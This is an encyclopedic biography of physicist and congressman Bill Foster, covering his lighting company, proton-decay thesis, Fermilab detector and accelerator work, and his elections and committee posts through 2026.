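# Bill Foster: from particle physics at Fermilab to the US House of Representatives

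## A lighting company and the search for proton decay, 1975–1984

Bill Foster (George William Foster, born in Madison, Wisconsin, on 7 October 1955) is an American physicist, businessman and Democratic politician. He represented the 14th district of Illinois in the US House of Representatives from 2008 to 2011 and has represented the state's 11th district since 2013. Before winning his first election at 52, he spent 22 years at Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory (Fermilab), the US Department of Energy's particle-physics laboratory in Batavia, Illinois. Only two research physicists, Vern Ehlers and Rush Holt, had reached Congress before him, and in 2017 Foster described himself as the only member with a PhD in physics. As a student, he helped start a company that makes lighting controls for theatres.

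### Electronic Theatre Controls

Electronic Theatre Controls (ETC) began with a visit to a university theatre. Foster was studying physics at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, and his younger brother Fred, who was taking theatre courses there, wanted to show him the lighting computer. Such a console stores the brightness of every lamp for each moment of a show, so an operator can set the whole stage's lighting with one button. In an interview with Johnson (2001), *Centerline Q&A*, Fred recalled three racks of electronics with no microprocessor, priced at a quarter of a million dollars. ETC's anniversary history gives the price as $150,000. Bill responded that they could do it for $5,000.

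Two friends, Gary Bewick and James Bradley, joined them. Bewick did the hardware, Bill wrote the software, and Fred supplied the knowledge of theatre. Bill remembers squeezing performance out of eight-bit microprocessors that ran at 1 MHz. A 150-kilobyte disk drive cost the partners $1,500. By Christmas 1976 they had a working console, later named the Mega Cue, in a box about three feet by one. Bill says he was 19 when they started, but Fred counts the company from a party on Christmas Eve 1975, when Bill was already 20. Bill is probably counting from their first plans.

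They sold the console through Colortran, a Californian manufacturer. In 1979 Colortran supplied lighting control systems to Disneyland, and by Fred's account ETC did all of the work. Foster designed and programmed the control system for the Main Street Electrical Parade, Disneyland's procession of illuminated floats, and he has found that this impresses many audiences more than anything else the company has done. He dates it to the early 1980s, but IB Madison's *Electronic Theater Controls* says the company was running the parade's float lighting in 1979. UW–Madison's *Still on stage after 40 years, Wisconsin firm grows beyond theater lighting* reports that ETC won Disney contracts in both 1979 and 1982, which may explain the difference. A further Disney order, for six consoles at $18,000 each, left ETC with the rights to the design, which gave it a product to sell under its own name.

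The firm had 600 employees and revenue of more than $108 million in 2000, according to Live Design's *Five Questions for Fred Foster*. By Foster's count, it had nearly a thousand employees in 2017. Its market share is less certain. Physics World's *Physicist wins by-election for US Congress* (2008) credited it with more than half of the theatre lighting equipment used in the United States. Three months later, Levine (2008), in *After the Particles, it’s Power to the People for Physicist-turned-Politico Bill Foster*, put it at about 70 per cent. Bill Foster sold his stake when he ran for office in 2007, and the employees have owned the whole company since February 2024.

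### From Madison to Harvard

Foster ran the firm full-time for a while after graduating, then went to Harvard for a doctorate. Published biographies give different dates for both degrees. Voteview's *FOSTER, Bill (1955-)* and Physics World date the bachelor's degree to 1975 and the PhD to 1984. But the University of Wisconsin's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin, lists him as "Bill '76", and the catalogue entry for his Harvard thesis, *An Experimental Limit on Proton Decay*, gives the year as 1983. His colleague Blewitt (1986), in *A Search for Free Proton Decay, and Nucleon Decay in O16*, dates the thesis to September 1983. The university and thesis records deserve more weight, so 1976 and 1983 are the better dates, though Harvard may not have conferred the doctorate until 1984.

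His supervisor was Lawrence Sulak, whom Foster credits with inventing the large water detectors that physicists use to look for proton decay. In 1979 Foster joined the collaboration that was building one.

### Why a proton might decay

An atom has electrons on the outside and protons and neutrons in its nucleus. A hydrogen nucleus is usually a single proton, and an oxygen nucleus contains eight. Each proton consists of three quarks. The electron belongs to a separate family of particles, the leptons. In the standard model, the theory that physicists had assembled by the early 1970s, quarks cannot turn into leptons. The proton is the lightest particle that three quarks can form, so it has nothing to decay into and should last for ever.

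In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow of Harvard proposed a grand unified theory, in which the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces are aspects of a single force that appears only at enormous energies. Their theory, called SU(5) after the mathematical symmetry it uses, is the simplest grand unified theory that can include the whole standard model. It puts quarks and leptons into common families and therefore requires a new particle, the X boson, that can change one into the other.

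Blewitt described how this would destroy a proton. Two of its three quarks fuse into an X boson, which immediately turns into an antiquark and a positron, the positively charged antiparticle of the electron. The antiquark combines with the remaining quark to form a neutral pion, a short-lived particle with about a seventh of the proton's mass. The decay is written p → e⁺ + π⁰.

The X boson would be about 10¹⁵ times heavier than the proton. A proton has far too little energy to make one, and the process can happen only because quantum mechanics allows a heavy particle to exist for an extremely short time. The X boson's large mass reduces the decay rate by a factor of (m/M)⁴, where m is the proton's mass and M the X boson's. The fourth power makes the predicted lifetime imprecise, since a proton would live 81 times longer if the X boson were three times heavier. In September 1983 the American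 Institute of Physics (AIP) gave the SU(5) lifetime in its magazine *Physics Today* as about 2 × 10²⁹ years, uncertain by perhaps more than two orders of magnitude.

The universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. But a proton's lifetime is an average, so a few protons in a large enough collection would decay every day.

Water is a cheap source of protons and makes their decay visible. Light travels through water at about three quarters of its speed in a vacuum, so a fast charged particle can overtake it. When this happens, the particle gives off a cone of bluish light, called Cherenkov radiation, at about 41 degrees to its path. The positron from a decaying proton would do this. The pion has no charge, but it breaks up almost instantly into two gamma rays, which produce showers of electrons and positrons that also give off this light. Since the proton starts nearly at rest, the positron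 and the pion must fly off in opposite directions with nearly equal energies. The sign of a decay would therefore be two back-to-back cones of light from particles with a combined energy close to 940 million electronvolts (MeV), the energy contained in the proton's mass.

### The detector in the salt mine

In particle physics, a detector records the particles produced by a collision or a decay. The Irvine–Michigan–Brookhaven (IMB) collaboration, named after two universities and a national laboratory, built its detector nearly 2,000 feet underground in the Morton salt mine at Fairport Harbor, Ohio, by Lake Erie. It was a pool of about 8,000 tonnes of purified water. The Bill Foster campaign website describes it as a 60-foot cube, but Blewitt gives its dimensions as 24 by 18 by 19 metres (about 79 by 59 by 62 feet).

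The pool was deep underground so that rock would stop most muons, charged particles that cosmic rays create in the atmosphere and that also produce Cherenkov light. Almost three muons a second still crossed the pool.

The group mounted 2,048 phototubes, sensors that turn faint flashes of light into electrical pulses, about a metre apart on all six sides of the water. *Experimental Limits on Nucleon Decay and ΔB = 2 Processes* (Jones, Bionta and colleagues, 1984) reports that the electronics saved an event if at least 12 tubes fired within 60 nanoseconds, or if at least three did in each of two 64-tube patches. For each tube, the electronics stored the arrival time of the light, the height of the pulse, and the time of any second pulse in the next few microseconds, which could mean that a muon had come to rest and decayed.

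The arrival times show where an event began. Light travels about 22 centimetres through water in a nanosecond, so the nearest tubes fire first, and a computer program can search for the starting point that fits all the times. A single tube was accurate to about 5 nanoseconds, or a metre of travel, but a proton decay could light as many as 180 tubes, and their errors largely average out. When Jones and colleagues tested the method by moving a laser-lit ball around the pool, they could use the tubes' signals alone to locate it to within about half a metre. The pattern of lit tubes gives the direction of each cone, and the amount of light gives its energy.

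A muon from outside starts to emit light at the edge of the pool, so the group counted only events that began at least two metres inward from the phototubes, in the inner 3,300 tonnes. This excluded muons but not neutrinos, which can pass through any depth of rock. About one neutrino a day struck something in the pool. Most of these collisions produced a single track, which lit only one side of the detector. A decay into a positron and a pion should produce two tracks more than 150 degrees apart, and the physicists could also check the tracks' total energy and how it was divided between them.

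### No decays

Foster designed the electronics that read out the phototubes and wrote software to simulate, fit and reconstruct events. The readout, which collected timed pulses from many tubes, was somewhat like a stage lighting console, which sends timed levels to many lamps. The simulation was essential for estimating how many real decays the selection would miss. Foster calculated that the analysis would catch 92 per cent of positron–pion decays in hydrogen but only 54 per cent of those in oxygen, where the nucleus often absorbs or deflects the pion before it gets out.

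The collaboration had filled the pool by the end of July 1982 and published its first result a year later, in *Search for proton decay into e+π0*. In 80 days of running, the physicists saw no event consistent with this decay in the 3,300 tonnes of water. They concluded, with 90 per cent confidence, that the proton's lifetime divided by the fraction of decays that take this route exceeds 6.5 × 10³¹ years.

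The figure is easy to check. Eighteen grams of water contain 6.0 × 10²³ molecules, and each molecule has ten protons, so 3,300 tonnes hold 1.1 × 10³³ protons. Eighty days is 0.22 of a year, which makes 2.4 × 10³² proton-years of observation. Dividing that by the SU(5) lifetime of 2 × 10²⁹ years gives about 1,200 expected decays. Blewitt, drawing on earlier theoretical work, assumed that 38 per cent of these would produce a positron and a neutral pion. Foster's two efficiencies average 62 per cent over all the protons in water, so the group should have found about 280 decays. The table repeats the calculation for longer lifetimes to allow for the uncertainty in the theory.

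| Proton lifetime (years) | Decays of all kinds in 80 days | Positron–pion decays the group should have found | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 1,200 | 280 | 0 |
| 2 × 10³⁰ | 120 | 28 | 0 |
| 2 × 10³¹ | 12 | 2.8 | 0 |

The published limit follows from the same numbers. If events occur at random and the average is 2.3, the probability of seeing none is one in ten. The 90 per cent limit is therefore 2.4 × 10³² × 0.62 ÷ 2.3, or 6.5 × 10³¹ years.

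In the bottom row, 2.8 events were expected and none was seen, which would happen about 6 per cent of the time even if the prediction were correct. With the 130 days of data in Foster's thesis, that probability fell to about 1 per cent. By then the detector had recorded some 30 million triggers, of which 112 were events that began in the inner volume, about as many as neutrinos should cause. None was a positron–pion decay, and Foster raised the limit to 1.1 × 10³² years. He concluded that the result was incompatible with the simplest version of SU(5) and with measurements other experimenters had reported. Another doctoral student, C. Wuest at Irvine, searched data from almost the same period for the same decay and also found none.

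The weak point was the oxygen, since a proton bound in an oxygen nucleus may, Blewitt argued, decay more slowly than a free one, perhaps at only a third of the rate. Most of the protons in the pool would then contribute less to the limit than the group had assumed. Foster had allowed for nuclear effects by calculating a separate limit of 3.1 × 10³¹ years from the hydrogen alone. Multiplied by the 38 per cent share, this gives a total lifetime of at least 1.2 × 10³¹ years, about 60 times the central SU(5) prediction but below the highest estimate, 4 × 10³¹ years. With 417 days of data, and after accounting for the oxygen problem, Blewitt had a limit of 3 to 4 × 10³¹ years and regarded the theory as ruled out.

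Other grand unified theories allow longer lifetimes, and no experiment can prove that protons never decay. By 1990, the IMB physicists had raised their limit to 5.5 × 10³² years. Three decades later, Takenaka, Abe and colleagues were still looking for the same decay with the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan, as they reported in *Search for proton decay via p→e+π0 and p→μ+π0* (2020). Foster calls his thesis a "(non)discovery", but he told Levine that a first result of this kind felt like "something that was only known to the creator of the Universe and me".

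### The supernova of 1987

Foster moved to Fermilab in 1984 to work on a detector for particle collisions but remained a member of the IMB collaboration. In August of that year, the group switched off the Ohio detector for an upgrade that would let it collect about four times as much light. On 23 February 1987, the detector recorded a burst of neutrinos from a supernova (an exploding star) in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small galaxy about 158,000 light-years away. Two other detectors picked up the same burst. The neutrinos arrived a few hours before the visible light because they escape from a collapsing star at once, while the light emerges only when the explosion reaches the surface.

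Nobody had measured neutrinos from a supernova before, and the American Physical Society (2024) treats the event as the beginning of neutrino astronomy. Such neutrinos carry only a few tens of MeV, and the original detector had a threshold of about 50 MeV, so it probably could not have detected them without the upgrade. Foster shared in the team's 1989 Bruno Rossi Prize, an award for high-energy astrophysics. He had by then been at Fermilab for about five years, and he presumably contributed to the discovery mostly by helping to design and build the detector as a student.

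## Detectors, chips and accelerators at Fermilab, 1984–2006

When Foster moved to Fermilab in 1984, the laboratory was turning its newest accelerator, the Tevatron, into a collider. The Tevatron, a ring 6.3 kilometres around, sent protons in one direction and antiprotons in the other, and brought the two beams together inside large detectors. An antiproton has the same mass as a proton but the opposite charge, so one set of magnets could steer both beams through the same pipe. The first collisions came in October 1985. Holmes and Shiltsev (2013), in *The Legacy of the Tevatron in the Area of Accelerator Science*, describe the machine as the first accelerator ring of its kind with superconducting magnets. It was the world's highest-energy accelerator until 2010, when it was overtaken by the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva.

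### CDF and the top quark

Physicists collide particles because the energy of a collision can turn into the mass of new particles. For most of the 1990s, a Tevatron collision had an energy of 1,800 GeV (a GeV is 1,000 MeV), equivalent to the mass of about 1,900 protons. Most collisions produce only familiar light particles, so the physicists needed a great many collisions and a way to pick out the rare exceptions.

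The 5,000-ton Collider Detector at Fermilab (CDF) surrounded one of the collision points. Charged particles left tracks in gas-filled chambers inside a magnetic field, and the curve of each track gave the particle's momentum. Farther out, calorimeters absorbed the particles and measured their energy. In the 1980s the beams crossed every 3.5 microseconds and produced 50,000 to 75,000 raw events a second, far more than CDF could record. Fast electronics called the trigger selected at most about 100 a second to keep.

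Foster worked on both the tracking and the trigger. *Design and Construction of the CDF Central Tracking Chamber* (Bedeschi, Berge and colleagues, 1987) has about 20 authors, including Foster. In such a chamber, a passing particle knocks electrons out of gas atoms, and the time they take to drift to the nearest wire shows how far from it the particle passed. Foster had used arrival times in a similar way to locate events in the Ohio water detector. *A Fast Hardware Track-Finder for the CDF Central Tracking Chamber* (Foster, Freeman and colleagues, 1987) has only four authors, with Foster as lead author. It describes a circuit that searched the chamber's signals for tracks, so the trigger could use tracks without waiting for a computer to reconstruct the whole event.

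Foster also wrote software. His campaign website shows a top quark event drawn by a display program he wrote in about 1990, and Scientific American's *From Physics to Politics* (2008) credits him with tools that helped physicists sift the data.

The top quark was the last of the six quarks in the standard model to be found. Its mass is about 173 GeV, or 184 times the proton's. Collisions usually produce it together with its antiparticle, and producing the pair takes nearly 350 GeV. CERN's proton–antiproton collider reached 630 GeV, but a proton's energy is spread among its constituents, and normally only one from each side takes part in a violent collision. At CERN those two would have needed to carry more than half of the total energy, which happens very rarely. At the Tevatron they needed only a fifth. Foster told Levine that while looking at candidate events, he realised the top quark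 was so heavy that only Fermilab could discover it.

CDF published the first evidence for the top quark in 1994. In 1995 CDF and D0, the Tevatron's other large detector collaboration, jointly announced its discovery. Physics World dates the discovery to 1994, probably because of the earlier paper. Each collaboration had several hundred members. Foster was an early builder of the equipment and also worked on the analysis, so his campaign's wording, that "Bill and his equipment participated in the discovery", is fair.

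### A chip for very large and very small pulses

Many calorimeters produce light and read it with phototubes, as the Ohio detector did. The charge in each phototube pulse is proportional to the energy, so the electronics have to convert that charge into a number. This is difficult because the same phototube may receive a faint flash from one collision and a flash 100,000 times brighter from the next. The circuit also has to be ready again before the beams next cross.

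In the early 1990s Foster and a group of Fermilab engineers set out to do this every 16 nanoseconds. *A Pipelined Multiranging Integrator and Encoder ASIC for Fast Digitization* (Yarema, Foster and colleagues, 1992) describes their design for an ASIC, a chip built for one particular job. The approach came from a readout plan that Foster and others wrote in 1991 for a detector at the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas that Congress cancelled in 1993.

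The fastest kind of converter, a flash converter, compares a voltage with every possible level at once. It needs 255 comparators to produce an 8-bit number and 262,143 to produce an 18-bit one. According to *A high speed, wide dynamic range digitizer circuit for photomultiplier tubes*, which describes a circuit built around the Fermilab chip, nobody had previously been able to digitise such signals because there were no fast converters with a wide range.

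A calorimeter does not need 18 bits of precision. In *The Design of a Charge Integrating, Modified Floating Point ADC Chip* (2003), Zimmerman and Hoff, two of Foster's co-authors, explained that a calorimeter's percentage error falls as the energy rises, but only to a certain limit. Beyond that point, extra digits add no useful information. The Fermilab chip therefore uses a binary version of scientific notation, with a few significant digits (the mantissa) and a power of two (the exponent).

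It does this in four steps:

1. A splitter divides the incoming current into ten parts, each half as large as the one before, and each part charges its own capacitor. The voltage on a capacitor shows how much charge it has collected.
2. A comparator on each capacitor checks whether the voltage has passed a fixed limit.
3. The number of capacitors over the limit becomes the exponent. The chip sends the voltage of the most sensitive capacitor still within the limit to an 8-bit flash converter, which produces the mantissa.
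4. The chip empties the capacitors.

Together, these steps take longer than 16 nanoseconds, so the chip has four sets of capacitors. While one set collects charge, the others are at later steps, which lets the chip measure every pulse.

With the paper's numbers, a 10-nanosecond pulse of 200 microamperes (μA) would add 2 volts to the most sensitive capacitor. The chip also adds a small constant current to every signal, which puts about 1 volt on that capacitor in 16 nanoseconds. The total of 3 volts is over the 2-volt limit. The next capacitor receives half as much of both currents and reaches 1.5 volts. It and the other eight are within the limit. One capacitor is over the limit, so the exponent is 1. The converter divides the interval from 1 to 2 volts into 256 steps, so 1.5 volts gives a mantissa of 128. With an exponent of 1, the scale starts at 100 μA and each step is worth 0.78 μA. The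 pulse was therefore 100 + 128 × 0.78, or about 200 μA.

| Exponent | Pulse current (μA) | One step (μA) | Step as a share of the pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–100 | 0.39 | 0.4% or more |
| 1 | 100–300 | 0.78 | 0.3–0.8% |
| 2 | 300–700 | 1.6 | 0.2–0.5% |
| 9 | 51,100–102,300 | 200 | 0.2–0.4% |

The largest pulse is about 260,000 times the smallest step. An ordinary binary number would need 18 bits to cover that range, but the chip uses 12, with four for the exponent and eight for the mantissa.

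By May 1992 the group had tested three partial chips, and a fourth was in production. The splitter divided the current in the intended ratios to within 1 per cent, and its output did not change measurably over a temperature range of 35 °C.

The 1992 paper calls the device the Digital Photomultiplier Chip. The same five authors renamed it the QIE a year later in Yarema, Foster and colleagues (1993), *A fast, wide range charge integrator and encoder ASIC for photomultiplier tubes*. QIE stands for charge integrator and encoder (Q is the usual symbol for electric charge). Both papers give the same purpose, 16-nanosecond interval and range of 18 to 20 bits, so the chip that Foster's campaign describes without naming is the QIE.

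Foster's campaign says he led the team, and its awards page names Ray Yarema, Tom Zimmerman, Jim Hoff and Maher Sarraj as members. The same four are his co-authors on both papers, with Yarema as first author and Foster as second. The campaign's phrase "Bill's design" gives him too much credit. Foster probably worked out what the chip had to do and how it would fit into a detector, while the engineers did much of the detailed circuit design.

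Other experiments soon adopted the idea. *A second generation charge integrator and encoder ASIC* describes a version for KTeV, a Fermilab experiment on short-lived particles called kaons. Hoff's *SMQIE* (1999) presents another for the upgraded CDF. MINOS, a Fermilab neutrino experiment, also used the chip in its near detector, where the signal went to eight ranges, as *The magnetized steel and scintillator calorimeters of the MINOS experiment* (2008) explains.

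The longest-lived version was made for CMS, one of the two largest detectors at the LHC. Zimmerman and Hoff reduced the number of ranges to four, each five times less sensitive than the last, and put the converter on the same chip. The chip measures a pulse every 25 nanoseconds. A later model, the QIE11, covers almost 17 bits of range with an 8-bit output, according to *Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023). It reads silicon sensors instead of phototubes. Foster's principle has been in use for three decades, though other people designed the later chips.

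### The Antiproton Recycler

In 1994 Foster turned from detectors to accelerators. The Tevatron's main limitation was its supply of antiprotons, which have to be made, unlike protons, which are easy to get from hydrogen. About every two seconds, Fermilab fired 120 GeV protons at a metal target and collected the few antiprotons that came out. In its technical design report for the Recycler, Fermilab (1996) put the yield at about 15 stored antiprotons for every million protons. By 2011 the Tevatron needed 2.9 × 10¹² antiprotons to fill its beam, which weighed about five trillionths of a gram and took almost 12 hours to make even at the best production rate.

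New antiprotons have a wide range of speeds and directions. Operators have to reduce this spread, a process called cooling, before they can pack the particles into a narrow beam. Fermilab initially used stochastic cooling, which measures the average error in a small sample of the beam and corrects it with an electric kick. This method becomes slower as the number of particles grows. The existing storage ring, the Accumulator, lost efficiency at about 2 × 10¹² antiprotons and could not hold more than 2.5 × 10¹², according to *Experiences with Permanent Magnets at the Fermilab Recycler Ring* (Volk, 2012).

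Foster and his colleague Gerald Jackson proposed hanging a second storage ring, 3.3 kilometres in circumference, near the ceiling of a tunnel that Fermilab was already digging for another accelerator, the Main Injector. Holmes, Moore and Shiltsev (2011), in *Overview of the Tevatron Collider Complex*, report that the laboratory added the ring partway through the Main Injector project and paid for it from expected savings.

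The designers planned to empty the Accumulator into the new ring regularly, so that the older ring could keep working at its most efficient. The new ring would also store antiprotons more safely. In 35 weeks of earlier running, Fermilab had lost or dumped 14.5 per cent of the antiprotons it had collected. But the designers expected most of the benefit to come from reusing antiprotons, which gave the Recycler its name. At the planned collision rate, collisions would use up only about 5 per cent of the antiprotons in the first hour, and fewer in later hours as the beams spread out. Most would still be circulating when the operators ended a run. The Recycler would take them back, cool them and return them to the Tevatron.

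### Why permanent magnets

Most accelerators need electromagnets, because the magnetic field has to grow as the particles gain energy. The Recycler only had to hold antiprotons at a constant 8 GeV, so a weak, fixed field of about 0.14 tesla was enough. Permanent magnets could provide it without power supplies, heavy cables or cooling water, and a power cut would be less likely to destroy the beam.

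*Permanent Magnet Design for the Fermilab Main Injector Recycler Ring*, a 1995 paper by Foster, Bertsche and colleagues, compared several magnet materials. The designers chose strontium ferrite, a cheap ceramic that carmakers use in large quantities. Alnico, an older magnetic alloy, would have cost about ten times as much, and samarium cobalt about 30 times. Ferrite bricks provided the magnetic field, and carefully machined iron on either side of the beam gave the field the right shape.

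Ferrite loses about 0.2 per cent of its strength for each degree Celsius of warming, which is too much for a storage ring because it needs a much steadier field. The team put strips of an iron–nickel alloy between the bricks to divert some of the magnetism away from the beam. As the temperature rises, the ferrite weakens but the alloy diverts less, and the two effects nearly cancel. The field of the finished magnets changed by only about 0.004 per cent per degree. To correct small differences between magnets, the builders measured each bending magnet, and within a day a computer-controlled machine cut a steel end piece to fit it.

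The citation for Foster's energy award from the Department of Energy gives no figure for the electricity saved, so the saving can only be estimated roughly. Copper coils with a moderate current density of 2 amperes per square millimetre would use nearly 400 watts per metre to produce the same field across the magnets' two-inch gap. The ring has about 1,350 metres of bending magnets, so the saving is around half a megawatt, excluding the pumps for cooling water.

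The campaign says that Fermilab's beams pass through more than 500 magnets that Foster designed. Volk counts 484 permanent magnets in the Recycler, and similar magnets in a beam line that feeds the Main Injector may account for the rest. But the 1995 paper has nine authors, and the papers on the focusing and injection magnets have other lead authors. The claim that Foster co-invented the Recycler has better support. Volk, who worked on the project, calls Foster and Jackson "the driving force" in its conception, design and construction.

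### What the Recycler did

Fermilab finished the ring in 1999, and collisions resumed in 2001. The table compares the plan with the results. Luminosity measures how densely the beams meet and is proportional to the number of collisions per second.

| | Plan in 1996 | Result by 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Antiprotons in the ring | 2.5 × 10¹² | Usually 3.5–4.5 × 10¹², at most 6 × 10¹² |
| Reuse of antiprotons | The main benefit | Never done |
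| Cooling | Stochastic | Stochastic, plus electron cooling from 2005 |
| Typical peak luminosity (per cm² per second) | 2 × 10³² | 3.4 × 10³² |

The Recycler was never used to recover antiprotons from the Tevatron. Operators would first have had to remove the protons at full energy, which proved difficult. Holmes and colleagues add that electron cooling made recovery unnecessary. In this method, a beam of electrons travels beside the antiprotons at the same speed for 20 metres and takes up some of their random motion. Unlike stochastic cooling, it does not slow down as the number of antiprotons grows, so the ring could hold far more of them in a dense beam. Fermilab was developing the technique while it built the Recycler, but the original design did not depend on it.

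Scientific American credited the Recycler with more than doubling the Tevatron's collision rate by storing antiprotons "for reinjection". *The Fermilab Permanent Magnet Antiproton Recycler Ring*, an early description of the project, had predicted a gain of that size. Holmes and colleagues list the improvements made between 2001 and 2011 with the gain from each. The four that directly involve the Recycler have gains of 8, 25, 25 and 15 per cent, which together raise the luminosity by a factor of 1.9, close to the prediction. All the improvements made over that decade raised the peak luminosity about 54-fold.

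### Prizes

Foster's awards page includes the citation for each of his prizes, and the American Physical Society publishes the same citation for the most recent one.

| Year | Award | Stated reason | Shared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Fellowship of the American Physical Society | Large-scale electronics for particle physics, and a leading role in designing the Recycler | – |
| 1998 | Department of Energy, Federal Energy and Water Management Award | Saving energy and water in the federal government | Gerald Jackson, James Volk |
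| 1999 | Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, Particle Accelerator Science and Technology Award | First large-scale use of permanent magnets to carry beams, in the Recycler and the line feeding the Main Injector | Gerald Jackson |
| 1999 | Fermilab technology award | The digital photomultiplier chip | – |
| 2022 | American Physical Society, Wilson Prize | Leadership in developing Fermilab's modern accelerator complex | Stephen Holmes |

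The Wilson Prize is for work on particle accelerators. Its citation mentions neutrino and precision physics as well as the Tevatron, because the accelerators that supplied the collider stayed in use after Fermilab shut it down in September 2011. Holmes and Shiltsev reported in 2013 that all of them, including the Recycler, were still running in somewhat different roles. Foster had left the laboratory in 2006 to work in politics.

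## Elections and committee work in Congress, 2007–2026

Foster traces his move into politics to his father, most fully in a talk, published in 2017, that he gives to persuade other scientists to run for office. His father, who had trained as a scientist, designed fire-control computers, which aim guns, for the Navy during the Second World War. He received weekly reports of how many people his team's equipment had killed, and became very unhappy about using his skills that way. After the war he became a civil rights lawyer and wrote much of the enforcement language behind the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Foster's mother had worked in Washington for Paul Douglas, an economist who represented Illinois in the Senate.

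After his father died, Foster read his papers and began to ask what fraction of his life he should spend serving other people. He calls this a question "that science cannot really answer for you". In August 2005, while still at Fermilab, he publicly attacked plans to repeal the federal estate tax, which its opponents called the death tax, and said the tax was really a "Rich Kids' tax".

After leaving the laboratory in 2006, Foster volunteered for Patrick Murphy, a Democrat running for the House in Pennsylvania. Murphy won, and Foster, then 51, interned in his congressional office. He likes to say that he started the 110th Congress (2007–2009) as an intern and ended it as a member.

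Campaigning required habits that Foster found unnatural. He was used to setting out the evidence before drawing a conclusion, but as a candidate he had to begin with the conclusion. He also had to repeat it constantly, because a typical voter might hear him for only a few seconds.

### The 2008 special election

Foster entered the race for Illinois's 14th district, west of Chicago, on 30 May 2007. He was challenging Dennis Hastert, a former Republican Speaker of the House who had held the seat for two decades. Hastert resigned that November, and the state called a special election to fill the rest of his term.

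On 5 February 2008 the parties held two primaries, one for the special election and one for the regular election in November. Foster's main rival in both was John Laesch, the Democratic candidate in 2006. Foster won the special primary by seven points but the regular one by only 398 votes out of 76,320. If he had lost the regular primary, he could have served for ten months at most.

His Republican opponent was Jim Oberweis, who owned a dairy company and had already lost three races for statewide office. Oberweis had Hastert's endorsement, but Chris Lauzen, the state senator he had beaten in the primary, refused to support him. Oberweis put $2.3 million of his own money into the race and Foster $1.8 million, and each national party added about $1 million. The Democrats spent much of their money on a television advertisement in which Barack Obama, then a senator running for president, praised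 Foster as a physicist and problem-solver. John McCain, the presumptive Republican nominee for president, supported Oberweis.

The *Chicago Tribune* endorsed Foster, partly because he said he would join the Blue Dogs, a group of conservative Democrats. The *Chicago Sun-Times* preferred Oberweis and called Foster "poorly informed".

On 8 March Foster won by 52,205 votes to 47,180, or 52.5 to 47.5 per cent. Bill Foster's campaign gives the margin as six points because of rounding, but it was five. The seat was the first in the House to change parties in a special election since 2004. The governor had chosen a Saturday hoping to raise turnout, but only 22 per cent of registered voters took part. Commentators credited much of the win to the growth of the suburbs, the split between Oberweis and Lauzen, and a Republican advertising campaign that many local people disliked. Foster's scientific background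 may also have helped.

Foster took the oath on 11 March and cast a deciding vote the same day on a proposal for an outside panel to investigate ethics complaints against House members. The vote was procedural and allowed the proposal to proceed, although his campaign describes it as the vote that passed the reform.

### Defeat and return

Foster beat Oberweis again in November 2008, by more than 15 points, with Obama at the top of the ballot. Two years later he lost to Randy Hultgren, a Republican state senator, even though the *Tribune*, the *Sun-Times* and the suburban *Daily Herald* all endorsed him. Turnout normally drops when there is no presidential contest, but Foster's vote fell by 47 per cent, from 185,404 to 98,645, while the Republican vote fell by only 17 per cent. A Green candidate took 7,949 votes, too few to account for Hultgren's lead of 13,724.

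The state then redrew its districts. In May 2011 Foster sold his house in Geneva, Illinois, moved to Naperville and announced that he would run in the new 11th district, which contained about a quarter of his old one. The Associated Press's *AP Race Call* (2024) describes the new district as leaning Democratic. Foster's opponent was Judy Biggert, a seven-term Republican. The district included half of her old territory but not her home. Foster won by 17 points.

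| Election | Republican opponent | Foster (%) | Opponent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 (14th district, special) | Jim Oberweis | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| November 2008 (14th) | Jim Oberweis | 57.7 | 42.3 |
| 2010 (14th) | Randy Hultgren | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| 2012 (11th) | Judy Biggert | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| 2014 (11th) | Darlene Senger | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 2016 (11th) | Tonia Khouri | 60.4 | 39.6 |
| 2018 (11th) | Nick Stella | 63.8 | 36.2 |
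| 2020 (11th) | Rick Laib | 63.3 | 36.7 |
| 2022 (11th, redrawn) | Catalina Lauf | 56.5 | 43.5 |
| 2024 (11th) | Jerry Evans | 55.6 | 44.4 |
| 2026 (11th) | Jeff Walter | 64.5 | 35.5 |

Foster's closest race since 2012 was in 2014, when he beat Darlene Senger by just under seven points. His strongest primary challenger was Rachel Ventura, who took 41 per cent of the vote in 2020. In 2024 the lawyer and author Qasim Rashid ran against him in the primary after Foster's support for Israel had angered progressives, according to the Cook Political Report's *Illinois IL-11 House 2026*. Foster won by 53 points.

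Foster's opponent in 2026 was Walter, the village president of Elburn, a small community in Kane County. Shaw Local (2026) reported after the March primary that Walter faced an experienced congressman with unusual support from both parties in the district. In late April, Walter had $9,075 in his campaign account and Foster had $2.3 million. Lissau (2026), in *Foster shakes off challenge by Elburn's Walter to retain 11th Congressional seat*, reported on election night that Walter had expected an uphill battle. Foster won by 174,344 votes to 96,060, his highest share of the vote in any general election. Most of his gain since 2024 was probably not due to Foster himself, since Democrats in four other Chicago-area districts gained 8 to 10 points.

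### Committee seats

House members do most of their detailed legislative work in committees. Foster has sat on the Financial Services Committee, which deals with banks, financial markets and housing, in every Congress he has served in. He has also sat on the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, but less continuously.

| Years | Science Committee | Leadership posts and special panels |
|---|---|---|
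| 2008–2011 | No | – |
| 2013–2015 | No | – |
| 2015–2017 | Yes | Member, task force on terrorism financing |
| 2017–2019 | Yes | – |
| 2019–2021 | Yes | Chair, Science subcommittee on Investigations and Oversight; chair, Financial Services task force on AI; member, select subcommittee on the coronavirus (from 2020) |
| 2021–2023 | Yes | The same three |
| 2023–2025 | No | Ranking member, Financial Services subcommittee on Financial Institutions and Monetary Policy |
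| 2025–2026 | Probably | Ranking member for financial institutions |

Only members of the majority party can chair committees and subcommittees, so Foster's time as a chair matches the four years of Democratic control that began in 2019. When the Republicans regained the House, he became a ranking member, the senior member of the minority party on a committee or subcommittee.

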